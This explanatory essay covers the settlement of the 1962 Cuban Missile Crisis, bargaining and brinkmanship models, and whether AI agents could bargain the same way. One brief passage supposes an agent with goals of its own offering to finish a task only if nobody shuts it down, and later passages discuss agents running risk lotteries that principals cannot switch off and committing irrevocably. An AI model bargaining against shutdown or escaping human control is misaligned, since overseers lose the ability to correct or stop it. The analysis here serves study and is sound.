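# How the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis was settled, and whether AI agents could settle a crisis the same way

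## The crisis of October 1962 and the idea of crisis bargaining

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union was secretly installing in Cuba. It was the closest the two countries ever came to nuclear war. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, ended it with a settlement they negotiated in under a week, by letter and through go-betweens, while US warships surrounded the island. Political scientists call this kind of negotiation crisis bargaining. Each side can escalate, and both would lose badly if the crisis ended in open conflict.

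### Why the missiles went to Cuba

In April 1961, CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro's revolutionary government, but failed. The Kennedy administration then began Operation Mongoose, a secret programme against Castro. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, a short account by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Khrushchev and Castro agreed in July 1962 to place Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter another invasion.

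Defending Cuba was probably not Khrushchev's only motive. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of six decades of scholarship, weighs five motives and thinks no single one would have been enough. The strongest besides defending Cuba was to improve the nuclear balance. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, some of them not ready to fire, but more than 500 shorter-range missiles that could reach most of Europe. Moving some of those to Cuba would double or triple the number of warheads that could reach the United States, and Khrushchev did not want to wait years for better long-range missiles. He also needed a success after his farm reforms collapsed, and he resented the Jupiter missiles, US nuclear missiles stationed in Turkey and Italy. Kennedy's advisers initially suspected a fifth motive, a plan to trade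 the missiles for a Western retreat from Berlin, but nobody has since made a persuasive case for it.

Khrushchev underestimated how hard it would be for Kennedy to accept the missiles. Republicans were already calling his Cuban policy timid, congressional elections were due in November, and on 4 September Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive weapons on the island.

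### From the photographs to the quarantine

On 14 October a U-2, a high-altitude US spy plane, photographed the launch sites. According to the JFK Library, at 8:45 a.m. on 16 October McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy what the pictures showed. Kennedy called in a small group of advisers, later named the Executive Committee or ExComm, and secretly taped their meetings.

Most of the group leaned at first towards bombing the sites, but opinion shifted over four days, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, the State Department's digest of its own records. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Maxwell Taylor, doubted that an air strike would destroy everything. Others feared the reaction of US allies. On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House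 and defended the arms shipments to Cuba without mentioning the missiles. Kennedy did not reveal that he knew about them. Two days later the advisers were still split, with McNamara for a naval blockade and Bundy, Taylor and the Joint Chiefs for the strike. Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered the air force to be ready to strike in a day or two in case it failed.

On the evening of 22 October, in his *Radio and Television Report to the American People* (1962), Kennedy revealed the missile sites and announced a "quarantine" on all offensive weapons bound for Cuba. He avoided the word "blockade" because a blockade legally implied a state of war. He warned that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union, and he called on Khrushchev to withdraw the weapons. The quarantine took effect on 24 October, and that afternoon Soviet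 ships began to turn back.

### How Khrushchev decided

Khrushchev made the Soviet decisions with the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, which he chaired. Its members were already meeting on the night of Kennedy's speech because they knew an announcement was coming. The Wilson Center Digital Archive, a collection of translated Cold War documents, has the notes of several of their meetings. Khrushchev was defiant in public. On 24 October he wrote to Kennedy that the blockade was an act of aggression and refused to comply with it.

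In private the next day, 25 October, Khrushchev took a different line. According to the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), he told his colleagues that they might have to dismantle the missiles, and that in return they should ask for firm guarantees that the Americans would not attack Cuba. He thought this a decent trade because the Soviet Union could still strike the United States from its own territory and Cuba would be safe for another two or three years. He also suggested a partial version, in which they would remove one type of missile and keep the others in Cuba. Everyone present supported him.

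Kennedy knew nothing of this. On 26 October he told his advisers that it looked as though only an attack would get the missiles out, though he wanted to give diplomacy a little more time. That evening a long letter from Khrushchev arrived, hinting at the exchange that the Presidium had approved. On 27 October Khrushchev added a demand in a second letter that the Jupiters leave Turkey. The same day a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and forces in Cuba shot down another, killing its pilot.

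### The terms

Kennedy answered that evening, and his staff gave the text to the press as well as to the Soviet embassy. *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (Kennedy, 1962) set out the bargain in two numbered points. The Soviet Union would remove its offensive weapons from Cuba under United Nations supervision and send no more. Once the UN had arrangements in place to check this, the United States would lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba. That night the president's brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, added a secret term by telling the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the US missiles in Turkey would also be removed within four or five months.

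The Presidium met again on 28 October. According to notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Khrushchev dictated his reply to Kennedy during the meeting, then a letter to Castro, whose consent he had not sought. Soviet media broadcast the reply the same day. Khrushchev (1962) announced in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* that he had ordered the weapons dismantled, crated and returned to the Soviet Union. He explained that Kennedy's assurance against an invasion had removed the motive for arming Cuba.

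The two governments negotiated for another three weeks after the thirteen days that accounts of the crisis often cover. Castro refused to let UN inspectors into Cuba, so US ships pulled alongside the departing Soviet freighters and counted 42 missiles. Kennedy then insisted that the Soviet IL-28 bombers in Cuba were offensive weapons too, which Khrushchev disputed. On 20 November Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them within 30 days, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine that afternoon, before the bombers had left. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1962) said that there had still been no inspection on the ground, so he gave his assurance of peace in the Caribbean on the condition that the weapons stayed out, under adequate verification, and that Cuba did not export aggression.

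The two governments never signed a treaty. After further weeks of talks, they wrote jointly to the UN secretary-general to admit that they could not agree on a formal text. The settlement consisted of letters, public statements, a private assurance, and what each government then did.

### The bargaining range

According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022), Kennedy privately put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. That was a guess, but believing it gave him a strong reason to settle. Khrushchev had the same reason, telling the Presidium, "If we fire, they will also fire." Even so, the two leaders might not have reached a deal, and putting numbers on a much simpler quarrel helps show why.

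Suppose that sides A and B both claim a stretch of seabed worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of taking all of it and B has a 40% chance. Fighting costs A 20 and B 10, whoever wins. So A can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from a fight, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A more than 40 and B more than 30 is better for both than fighting. A's share can therefore lie anywhere between 40 and 70. This is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to open conflict. In general, if A wins with probability *p*, the good is worth *V*, and the costs are *a* and *b*, then A's share *x* must satisfy

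$$pV - a < x < pV + b$$

The width of the range is *a* + *b*, here 30, which is the amount a fight would destroy. The range therefore exists whenever a fight would destroy anything. Making one side stronger moves the range along the line but does not close it, and a more destructive war widens it.

The example assumes that the sides can divide the good at any point, which is harder with missiles in Cuba than with seabed. But a government that cannot divide the main item can add others to the bargain, such as a promise not to invade, and this has much the same effect.

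### Why bargaining fails inside the range

If a settlement that both sides prefer to war nearly always exists, we need to explain why wars happen. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard answer in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". He set aside leaders who are irrational, who enjoy war, or who do not suffer from it themselves, and thought that two things could still stop sensible people from finding such a settlement.

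One is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own forces or resolve and the other does not. Resolve is how much risk or loss a side will bear rather than give way. In the seabed example, suppose A does not know whether B's cost of fighting is 10, as before, or 30. If it is 30, B can expect only 10 from a fight and would let A have up to 90. A has to make one final demand. If A asks for just under 70, B accepts either way. If A asks for just under 90, B accepts if its cost is 30 but fights if its cost is 10, which leaves A with 40. The larger demand is better for A on average whenever A thinks it more than 60% likely that B's cost is 30. So A may sensibly ask for just under 90, be wrong about B, and end up in a fight, although any division giving A between 40 and 70 would have suited both.

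B could try to prevent this by telling A the truth, but a B with high costs would also claim that its costs were low. Fearon argues that ignorance is hard to overcome because each side gains by exaggerating; otherwise the two could simply tell each other what they know. Kennedy was in A's position on 26 October. The Presidium had endorsed a trade the day before, but Khrushchev had sent him only a refusal to comply.

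Fearon's other explanation is the lack of credible commitment. A commitment is credible when the other side has reason to expect that the promise or threat will be carried out. Suppose A and B agree on 55 for A and 45 for B, but A's navy is growing, and in a year A would win a fight with 95% probability. A could then expect 75 from fighting, so it would no longer accept 55, and B could get at most 25, whereas B can expect 30 by fighting today. Even if A sincerely promises to stick to 55 and B believes A is sincere, nothing will hold A to its promise once the balance has shifted. B therefore fights now, although both would prefer the agreed division if they could make it last.

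Each side had reason to doubt that the other would keep the bargain over Cuba. Once the missiles were at sea, Khrushchev would have given up the weapons meant to deter an invasion in return for a promise that there would be none. Kennedy had heard Soviet officials say that the arms were purely defensive while crews were building the launch sites. His suspicion had some basis, since Khrushchev told the Presidium, in the same speech in which he proposed the trade, that the missiles could appear in Cuba again if necessary.

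### AI agents as bargainers

Neither obstacle depends on the bargainers being human or the weapons being nuclear. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions and makes offers over many steps without needing approval for each one. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two agents are in a crisis, in the sense used above, when each can damage what the other is meant to protect and both would be worse off if they did.

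Two coastal states that dispute a fishing ground might each put an agent in charge of their unmanned patrol boats. Each agent can move boats closer, jam the other's radar within limits set by its navy, and offer to pull back if the other does. A collision could start a fight that neither government wants. Neither agent knows how much damage the other's government would tolerate, and neither can be sure that an agreed withdrawal will still hold hours later, because a commander may change the instructions.

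Disputes between firms have smaller stakes but the same structure. For example, a software supplier's billing agent claims that a hospital group owes 100,000 dollars, and the hospital group's purchasing agent disputes the bill. The supplier's agent can cut off access to the software, and the hospital group's agent can stop all payments and move its business to a competitor. A week of this would cost each firm a large part of the disputed sum, so both would prefer to settle on a partial payment within some range. But each agent knows only its own firm's limit and has good reason to make that limit seem stricter than it is.

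In both cases the agents bargain for somebody else. An agent might also bargain for itself, if it has goals that its principal did not give it. For example, it could offer to finish a task only if nobody shuts it down afterwards. Its promises would then be harder to rely on, because no government or firm would stand behind them.

Kennedy and Khrushchev each misjudged what the other would accept, and each had reason to distrust the other's word. They still settled, helped by devices such as pressure that either could call off, messages that a government could disown, and a concession that stayed secret. The question is which of these devices AI agents could use in a crisis of their own, and what would have to be true of the agents and the people behind them for the devices to work.

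## Brinkmanship: what kind of game the two leaders were in

Brinkmanship means raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, to make the other side give way. Game theorists have long used the missile crisis as their main example, and several have built mathematical models of it. They disagree about whether Kennedy and Khrushchev were practising brinkmanship. If the two leaders were, AI agents that used the same method would also have to risk disaster.

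### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road. A driver who swerves alone is humiliated, and if neither swerves, both die. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, base their model of the crisis on this game. Each side either concedes or defies. A side gains *W* by winning, loses *L* by conceding alone, and loses *C* in a disaster, where *C* is larger than *L*. The table sets *W* and *L* at 1 and *C* at 10, and lists Kennedy's result first in each pair.

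| | Khrushchev concedes | Khrushchev defies |
|---|---|---|
| **Kennedy concedes** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Kennedy defies** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. If Khrushchev defies, Kennedy gets −1 by conceding and −10 by defying, so he concedes. If Kennedy concedes, Khrushchev gets 1 by defying and 0 by conceding, so he defies. That is one equilibrium, and swapping the names gives another. So one side should win, but the payoffs are the same for both leaders and don't determine which. A settlement in which both concede is not an equilibrium, because either side could gain by defying at the last moment.

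In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If each concedes 90% of the time, the other can expect a payoff of −0.1 whether it concedes or defies, so it has no reason to change. Both sides then concede 81% of the time, one of them wins 18% of the time, and they crash 1% of the time. Because every outcome is possible, this equilibrium is a poor explanation of the one that happened. Zagare (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a survey of the models, calls the explanation very weak at best.

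In a game of chicken, a driver can break the tie by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. The other driver then knows that only he can prevent the crash. Kennedy did something like this on 22 October when he promised full retaliation for any missile fired from Cuba. But he also wanted Khrushchev to remove the missiles already there, and Khrushchev would hardly have believed that Kennedy would start a nuclear war over unfinished missile sites.

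### The threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling described a threat that does not require the other side to believe anything so unlikely. An ordinary threat has the form "if you do not comply, I will do this". In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling pointed out that an ordinary threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the threatener, as long as the other side believes it. A bluff has the same form, but the threatener does not intend to carry it out, so nothing happens if the other side ignores it.

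*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a third possibility, the threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener starts a process that he cannot entirely control and tells the other side that it may end in disaster. The other side only has to believe that he might fail to prevent disaster, not that he would choose it. Unlike a bluff, the threat creates a real danger from the moment he starts.

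A government therefore cannot raise the risk of war from 2% to 7% just by announcing it. It has to do something that makes both sides less sure that they can control events. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll tip us both into the water", the other will not believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row.

Schelling also imagined a pure version of brinkmanship, a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, with a small, known probability of setting off total war. The owner shows the other side that the box will keep running until they meet his demands, and that he cannot stop it. Each spin harms both sides by adding a little risk, even on days when nothing happens.

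A threat of this kind suits someone who wants the other side to undo something. Standing in an enemy's way and leaving the next move to him may be enough to stop him from advancing, but to make him retreat, the threatener has to start hurting him and continue until he goes. A small risk of disaster can work here because it leaves the enemy time to comply, whereas certain disaster would destroy both sides before anyone could.

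The risk of war has to be high enough to make Khrushchev back down and low enough for Kennedy to accept. Suppose Khrushchev would lose 1 by giving up the missiles and 10 in a war, and that the wheel spins once if he keeps them. At a risk of 5%, he expects to lose only 0.5 by keeping them, so he keeps them. Above 10%, he does better to give them up. Kennedy has to be willing to run the same risk in case Khrushchev misjudges it. If Kennedy would lose 5 in a war and would accept an expected loss of up to 1 to get the missiles out, he can tolerate any risk up to 20%, so a risk between 10% and 20% works. If he would also lose 10 in a war, his limit is 10% and no risk works.

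On this reading, imposing the quarantine was like rocking the boat. It was a small step that could not lead straight to nuclear war, but it put armed ships close together, and the longer it lasted, the greater the chance that somebody would make a mistake.

Zagare thinks the brinkmanship reading is wrong, partly because of the documents. The historian Marc Trachtenberg went through the White House transcripts and found nobody who wanted to keep raising the stakes to outbid the Soviets. Michael Dobbs, another historian of the crisis, concluded that Kennedy saw the quarantine as a way to buy time for a negotiated settlement. Soviet behavior does not fit the reading well either. Soviet forces were on full alert by 26 October, but Moscow did not let Washington know, and a government that wanted to frighten its opponent with a shared risk would have made the alert visible.

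His other reason is theoretical. Robert Powell, a political scientist, turned the idea into a formal model in which the two sides take turns to escalate, give up or attack, and each escalation adds a risk that neither controls. A crisis in that model ends in victory for one side or in disaster. Most historians now describe the actual ending as a compromise, since both leaders gave something up, and a pure contest of risk should not have ended that way.

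### Rival reconstructions

Zagare tests every model against three questions: why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, why the United States responded with a blockade and not an attack, and why both sides then settled. The game theorist Nigel Howard tried in 1971 to derive a compromise from Chicken. Steven Brams replaced Chicken with a different game, and R. Harrison Wagner built his 1989 model around the leaders' ignorance of each other. Zagare has since offered his own model.

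| Model | What it assumes | What it predicts | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard's metagames | Chicken, but each side can foresee the other's policy and adjust to it | A compromise, if both sides would fight rather than yield alone | Why the United States would carry out an attack that leads to its worst outcome |
| Brams's theory of moves | The sides take turns from an existing situation and look ahead | Soviet withdrawal under the blockade | Why the missiles went in, and why the blockade came first |
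| Wagner's learning model | Neither side knows the other's preferences, but each learns from the other's moves | A bargain, once Khrushchev has learned enough | Whether other endings would have been just as rational |
| Zagare's escalation game | Either side can escalate, and neither is sure whether the other would | A limited response, then withdrawal | The terms of the settlement |

Howard gave the Americans two choices, blockade or air strike, and the Soviets two, withdraw the missiles or keep them. If the Soviets can foresee the American choice, they have four policies to pick from, such as "withdraw if the Americans blockade, but keep the missiles if they strike". If the Americans can in turn foresee which policy the Soviets will pick, they have sixteen policies. The compromise, in which the Americans blockade and the Soviets withdraw, is then stable. The Soviets adopt the policy quoted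 above, and the Americans blockade in response to it and strike in response to any other.

Howard's solution requires the Americans to strike if the Soviets are determined to keep the missiles no matter what, and in Chicken that means war. Another American policy differs only in responding to that case with a blockade. It never does worse than the strike policy and sometimes does better. If the Soviets expect the Americans to follow it, however, they keep the missiles and win. Howard called it the policy of a sucker. John Harsanyi, one of the founders of the theory of games with private information, replied that nobody has good reason to expect an opponent to reject a policy that always does at least as well. Howard's compromise therefore depends on the same unbelievable threat of war that made Chicken a problem.

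In the online magazine Plus, Brams argues that Chicken is the wrong game for this crisis. In his version, the best outcome for the Americans is an air strike on missiles that the Soviets insist on keeping, which is the worst outcome for the Soviets. Whatever the two sides choose, one of them would do better by switching, so the game has no Nash equilibrium unless they choose at random. Brams then lets the sides look further ahead. If the Soviets went back on a withdrawal, the Americans would strike, the Soviets would withdraw again, and the Americans would fall back to a blockade. Both sides would be back where they started, so the Soviets have no reason to go back on the withdrawal.

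This is a neat account of why the settlement held, but it is less convincing about the Americans. An air strike was probably not the outcome Kennedy liked best, since he had already passed one over, partly for fear of a much larger war. A related method by Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel lets the players look only one move and one response ahead. It correctly produces the blockade and the withdrawal, but it ends with the Americans still blockading Cuba after the missiles are gone.

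Wagner argued that Khrushchev's actions make sense only if, when he sent the missiles, he thought Kennedy was unlikely to use force. In Wagner's account, Khrushchev learned more about what Kennedy would do by continuing construction after the quarantine began, and this made a bargain possible. This fits the Soviet records quite well. According to Dixit and colleagues, when the Presidium backed a trade on 25 October, it also agreed to look around for a better deal first.

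Zagare objects that Wagner worked backwards from what the leaders did to what they must have wanted, so his model was bound to fit. Wagner also believed that the Soviets had not put their bombers on alert, and used this as evidence against brinkmanship. He was wrong because the alert was secret, but that secrecy also counts against brinkmanship.

In Zagare's own model, a challenger makes a demand, and a defender can concede, resist at the same level, or escalate. If the defender resists, the challenger can escalate in turn. In one family of equilibria that fits 1962, the Soviets install the missiles because they expect no response, or one that comes too late. The Americans resist without escalating because they think escalation would probably lead to all-out war. The Soviets then revise their view of the Americans and withdraw. This explains the installation, the American response, and the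 withdrawal. But the game can end only in the status quo, a concession, a limited conflict, a victory for one side by escalation, or all-out war. None of these is a deal with terms, so the pledge on Cuba and the Turkish missiles fit only if "limited conflict" is interpreted to include them.

The political scientist Graham Allison concluded from his 1971 study of the crisis, *Essence of Decision*, that game theory could not explain it. He argued that governments do not choose like single players, because their organisations follow set routines and their decisions come out of struggles between officials who want different things. He thought these internal struggles explained the crisis best.

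Dixit and colleagues accept nearly all of Allison's evidence but draw a different conclusion. Kennedy and Khrushchev each led a coalition that included people they could not fully control, such as air force generals who still wanted to attack after the settlement. Brinkmanship depends on this lack of control, because a leader in complete control of his side cannot threaten the other side with a risk of disaster. Dixit and colleagues model the loss of control as a daily chance of disaster. This answers Allison only in part, because the model does not explain how the routines and rivalries produce that chance.

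### Thirteen days in thirteen steps

Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a game of Chicken played once a day from 16 to 28 October. Each day, both sides choose whether to concede or defy. If either concedes, the game ends. If neither does, disaster strikes with a probability set for that day, and if it doesn't strike, they play again the next day. The probability starts at 1% and rises daily, reaching 20% on 24 October, when the quarantine took effect, and 75% on Saturday 27 October. It is 100% on Sunday because US attack plans would have gone ahead by then.

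*W* and *L* are both 1, and both sides know this. Each side knows its own *C*, the amount it would lose in a disaster, but thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A side whose *C* is below 1 never concedes, because it would lose 1 by conceding and less than that in a disaster. Each side therefore believes there is a 10% chance that its opponent will never concede. A side whose *C* is above 1 concedes on the first day its *C* is above that day's threshold, so sides with a higher *C* concede earlier.

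The last day is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose that everyone with a cost above *M* has already conceded, so that the remaining costs run from 0 to *M*. Call the threshold *C*\*. The other side concedes with probability *q*, which is the part of the range above the threshold:

$$q = \frac{M - C^*}{M}$$

A side exactly at the threshold does equally well by conceding and by defying. If it concedes, it loses 1 unless the other side concedes too. If it defies, it gains 1 when the other side concedes and otherwise suffers the disaster:

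$$-(1-q) = q - (1-q)\,C^*$$

Rearranging this gives $C^* = 1 + q/(1-q)$. Since $q/(1-q)$ equals $(M - C^*)/C^*$, the right-hand side is just $M/C^*$, and so

$$(C^*)^2 = M$$

If the remaining costs run up to 1.8, the threshold is the square root of 1.8, or about 1.34. Sides with costs between 1.34 and 1.8, roughly a quarter of those left, concede. The other three-quarters defy, although they know that disaster is certain if the other side defies too.

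In the full solution, costs already range only up to 1.8 on the morning of Saturday 27 October, the second-to-last day. Some sides concede on Saturday, so Sunday begins with costs up to about 1.42. The threshold that day is 1.19, and only about one side in six concedes. The daily chance of a concession goes up and down over the crisis and falls at the end, because the sides still in the game are the least likely to give way.

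If the crisis reaches the Saturday, the chance of disaster that day is about 46%. Each side holds out with a probability of about 79%, so both hold out about 62% of the time, and disaster follows in 75% of those cases. Over the whole crisis, the chance of disaster is near 60%.

Dixit and colleagues warn that their inputs are informed guesses and their results only rough indications. They tried upper limits on *C* between 5 and 20, and the results changed little. The daily risks matter more. If neither side concedes before the Sunday, as neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev did, the model gives them only about a 4% chance of surviving until then. Either the world was very lucky in 1962 or the model's daily risks are too high.

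There is a particular reason to suspect the second. The model's middle values follow Kennedy's estimates, including the 20% chance of war he is said to have given on the day the quarantine began. If he meant, as seems natural, the chance that the crisis would end in war, then 20% is too high for a single day. The 60% also doesn't independently support Kennedy's later private guess of between one in three and even, because the model starts from his guesses.

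Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst on one of the working groups, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war far lower at the time, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They reasoned that the United States was so far ahead in nuclear weapons that Khrushchev would have to back down. Ellsberg later decided that the higher figures had been right, because he had not known how much control the leaders were losing. But Zagare notes that researchers have found no war that began by accident, not even the First World War. That is some evidence for a lower number, although there have been few nuclear crises to learn from.

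The model offers an explanation of why the crisis lasted so long. If the Presidium had already decided to back down by 22 October, as some accounts suggest, Khrushchev's cost of disaster in the model would be about 4.3, well towards the tough end of the scale. Another possible explanation, which Dixit and colleagues raise, is that both leaders underestimated the risk until the last two days. They also think Khrushchev may have started the crisis because he thought Kennedy had a high *C*.

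The model does not include compromise as an outcome. Dixit and colleagues say that brinkmanship can end in only three ways, with one side winning, the other winning, or disaster for both. If both concede on the same day, neither wins or loses, but this happens by coincidence rather than through a trade. It seems most likely that the rising risk explains why both leaders were in such a hurry by 27 October, and that the terms they settled on came from ordinary bargaining about what each of them needed.

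### Whether AI agents could practise brinkmanship

Nobody in 1962 could have built Schelling's black box and persuaded the other side that it worked as described, so the leaders had to rely on the real disorder of their own forces and could not estimate the risk to within a factor of a hundred. A software agent could come much closer to the box. It can publish a program that draws a random number at fixed intervals from a public source, causes a specified harm if the number falls in a certain range, and stops as soon as the other side complies. Both sides then know the exact risk, and the threatener needs no disorder to create it.

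In the previous section's example, the hospital group's agent offers 50,000 dollars and the software supplier's agent wants 60,000. The supplier's agent starts a program that has a 2% chance each hour of cancelling the contract for good. Cancellation would cost the hospital group 80,000 dollars and the supplier 50,000, so each hour has an expected cost of 1,600 dollars for the hospital group and 1,000 for the supplier. After a day there is a 38% chance that the contract is gone. If the hospital's agent is certain that the program will keep running, it does better to pay the extra 10,000 at once.

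But if it thinks a manager at the supplier will switch the program off within six hours, it does better to wait, since six hours cost it only about 9,600. The threat works only if the supplier has given up the power to stop the program. This is the main difficulty for AI agents. Firms and governments have good reasons, unrelated to bargaining, to want to be able to stop their agents. Any off switch the other side knows about weakens the lottery. The program removes the need for uncontrolled forces, but somebody still has to give up control over the program. The hospital's patients would also bear part of the risk without any say in it.

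Schelling thought that an automatic mechanism might be safer than a human one, because the other side has less reason to prolong the danger to test the threatener's nerve. Other accounts emphasize human nerve. McDermott, in the journal *International Security*, argues that leaders can turn chance into leverage because they differ in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience, and their opponents can never be sure of these traits. An AI agent might be much easier to read. If the supplier's agent has a copy of the model the hospital uses, it can run the copy a thousand times to find the level of risk at which the copy gives in. An agent that can be tested this way would lose every such contest unless its principal had fixed its response in advance.

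### Commitment races

If the supplier can start a lottery that nobody can stop, the hospital group can start one too, or it can publish a program that will not pay more than 50,000 dollars whatever happens. The first agent to do this and make sure the other knows can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown out the steering wheel. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a race to commit first could lead to disaster.

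His argument concerns agents that choose actions only by their expected results, ignoring how the situation came about. Such an agent threatens whenever it expects the victim to give in. It also gives in to any threat it believes, unless doing so would damage its reputation too much, because fighting back over something already done brings no benefit. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards. Among them, whoever commits first can dictate terms to whoever commits later, so every agent wants to commit as early as possible. "Early" depends more on what an agent knows than on clock time. An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own.

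The danger is that two agents commit in ignorance of each other. The Chicken table shows how large that danger has to be before committing stops being worthwhile. Let *r* be the chance that the other side has already committed without one's knowledge. By committing, a side gets 1 if the other has not committed and −10 if it has. By waiting, it gets 0 if the other has not committed, because the two then compromise, and −1 if it has. Committing is better when

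$$(1-r) - 10r > -r$$

which is true when *r* is below 10%. So agents that understand the game would hold back once they thought the risk of a collision was higher than that. This is some protection, but they have to estimate *r* at the very start, when they know least about each other, and the race gives them a reason not to wait until they know more.

Two agents can also end up in conflict without either trying to bully the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each decide to resist and punish anyone who bullies them, but they have different ideas of a fair division. Suppose two such systems must divide 100 hours of computing time, of which A could use all and B only 50, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. One well-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the division with the largest product of the two shares, which is 50 hours each. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky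 solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is about 67 hours for A and 33 for B. If A has bound itself to refuse less than 67 and B to refuse less than 50, their demands add up to 117 hours, so they cannot agree, and each regards the other as the bully. In Kokotajlo's example, the two systems meet many years after making their commitments and end up in all-out war.

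Kokotajlo argues that very capable systems may well see this coming and still face the incentive, since each gains by committing a little sooner than the other, even though all of them would gain if everyone waited. People could in theory play the same game, yet ruinous threats and fights are fairly rare among them. Kokotajlo thinks this is because people are bad at binding themselves. A person who swears lifelong revenge usually calms down, whereas an AI system can rewrite its own code. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and may care less about reputation if they do not expect to meet many others of similar power. He adds that brutal threats do happen where people live without any authority over them.

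He also considers whether any system foolish enough to be persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" might be persuaded by other bad arguments too, and so be too incompetent to do harm. He hopes this is true but would not rely on it. He is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and describes his claims as weakly held.

The most direct challenge is a 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). It originally argued that an agent can escape the other's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Its author then found what might be a fatal flaw in this argument and fell back on the smaller claim that both sides may still race and make commitments that overlap a little, but a good rule can keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

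The computing example shows what such a rule could look like. B thinks that 50 hours each is fair, and A insists on 67. B can accept A's terms with a probability of just under 75% instead of always refusing. A can then expect just under 50 hours from insisting, which is no better than accepting B's division. If A's program insists anyway, the talks break down about a quarter of the time instead of every time. B's refusal has become a threat that leaves something to chance. The rule limits the damage even if both programs have fixed their demands before they meet, but it can change A's demand only if A learns of it before committing.

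## Reversible pressure: the naval quarantine and the time it bought

Schelling's black box frightens an opponent because its owner cannot switch it off. Kennedy, by contrast, could have ended the quarantine on any day with a single order, and his advisers worked hard to keep it that way.

Pressure is graduated when one side raises it in steps and can wait after each step to see what the other does. It is reversible when the side applying it can stop and put things back roughly as they were. According to *Cordon Of Steel*, a naval history of the crisis, US planners already had a scheme for attacking Cuba from the air in three sizes: a raid on a single site, raids on every site of one type, or a broad assault. These options were graduated but not reversible, because even the smallest would probably have killed Soviet crews. A total blockade that stopped food and fuel from the first morning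 would have skipped the steps, though the ships could have gone home the next day. The quarantine was both graduated and reversible, because it began with weapons only and Kennedy could add fuel later or lift it.

### From air strike to quarantine

According to Dixit and colleagues, ExComm seriously discussed only attacks until the morning of 18 October. The options were to bomb the missile sites and probably the nearby anti-aircraft missiles, to bomb Soviet and Cuban aircraft on the ground as well, or to invade. McNamara had mentioned a blockade near the end of the meeting on 16 October, and he and a few others then worked out a version very close to the one Kennedy later ordered. But on the 18th Kennedy was still discussing a timetable for air strikes that weekend.

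George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that a strike without warning would be another Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy agreed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a massive attack, and thought a raid on the missile sites alone so dangerous and ineffective that they would rather do nothing. Civilians who had pictured a limited raid now had to choose between a blockade and something close to a war, and more of them moved to the blockade. The CIA also believed that some of the missiles were already operational, so their crews might fire them at American cities if the United States attacked.

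Most supporters of a blockade wanted to combine it with an ultimatum of 48 to 72 hours, and to attack when the time ran out. The blockade won a straw vote on 20 October by 11 to 6. Bundy, who was on the losing side, had started the week in favour of doing nothing and ended it in favour of a surprise attack. According to *Defusing the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an article from the maritime security think tank CIMSEC, McNamara argued that a quarantine would show Khrushchev that the president was determined without provoking a military response. Kennedy made his final decision on the afternoon of 21 October, choosing a blockade without a deadline.

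### A name that left room for another step

Navy planners had been calling the operation a "limited sea blockade". Kennedy wanted to avoid a word that implied war, and the change to "quarantine" also left room to escalate. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Admiral George Anderson, the head of the navy, told the Joint Chiefs after a White House meeting that if they called it a quarantine, they could still escalate to a blockade.

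The administration also wanted legal cover. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* record that on 22 October Secretary of State Rusk called the Rio Treaty, the mutual defence pact of the American states, the best legal basis. The Organization of American States approved the quarantine the next day by 19 votes to 0. Uruguay abstained because its delegate had no instructions, and joined the others two days later.

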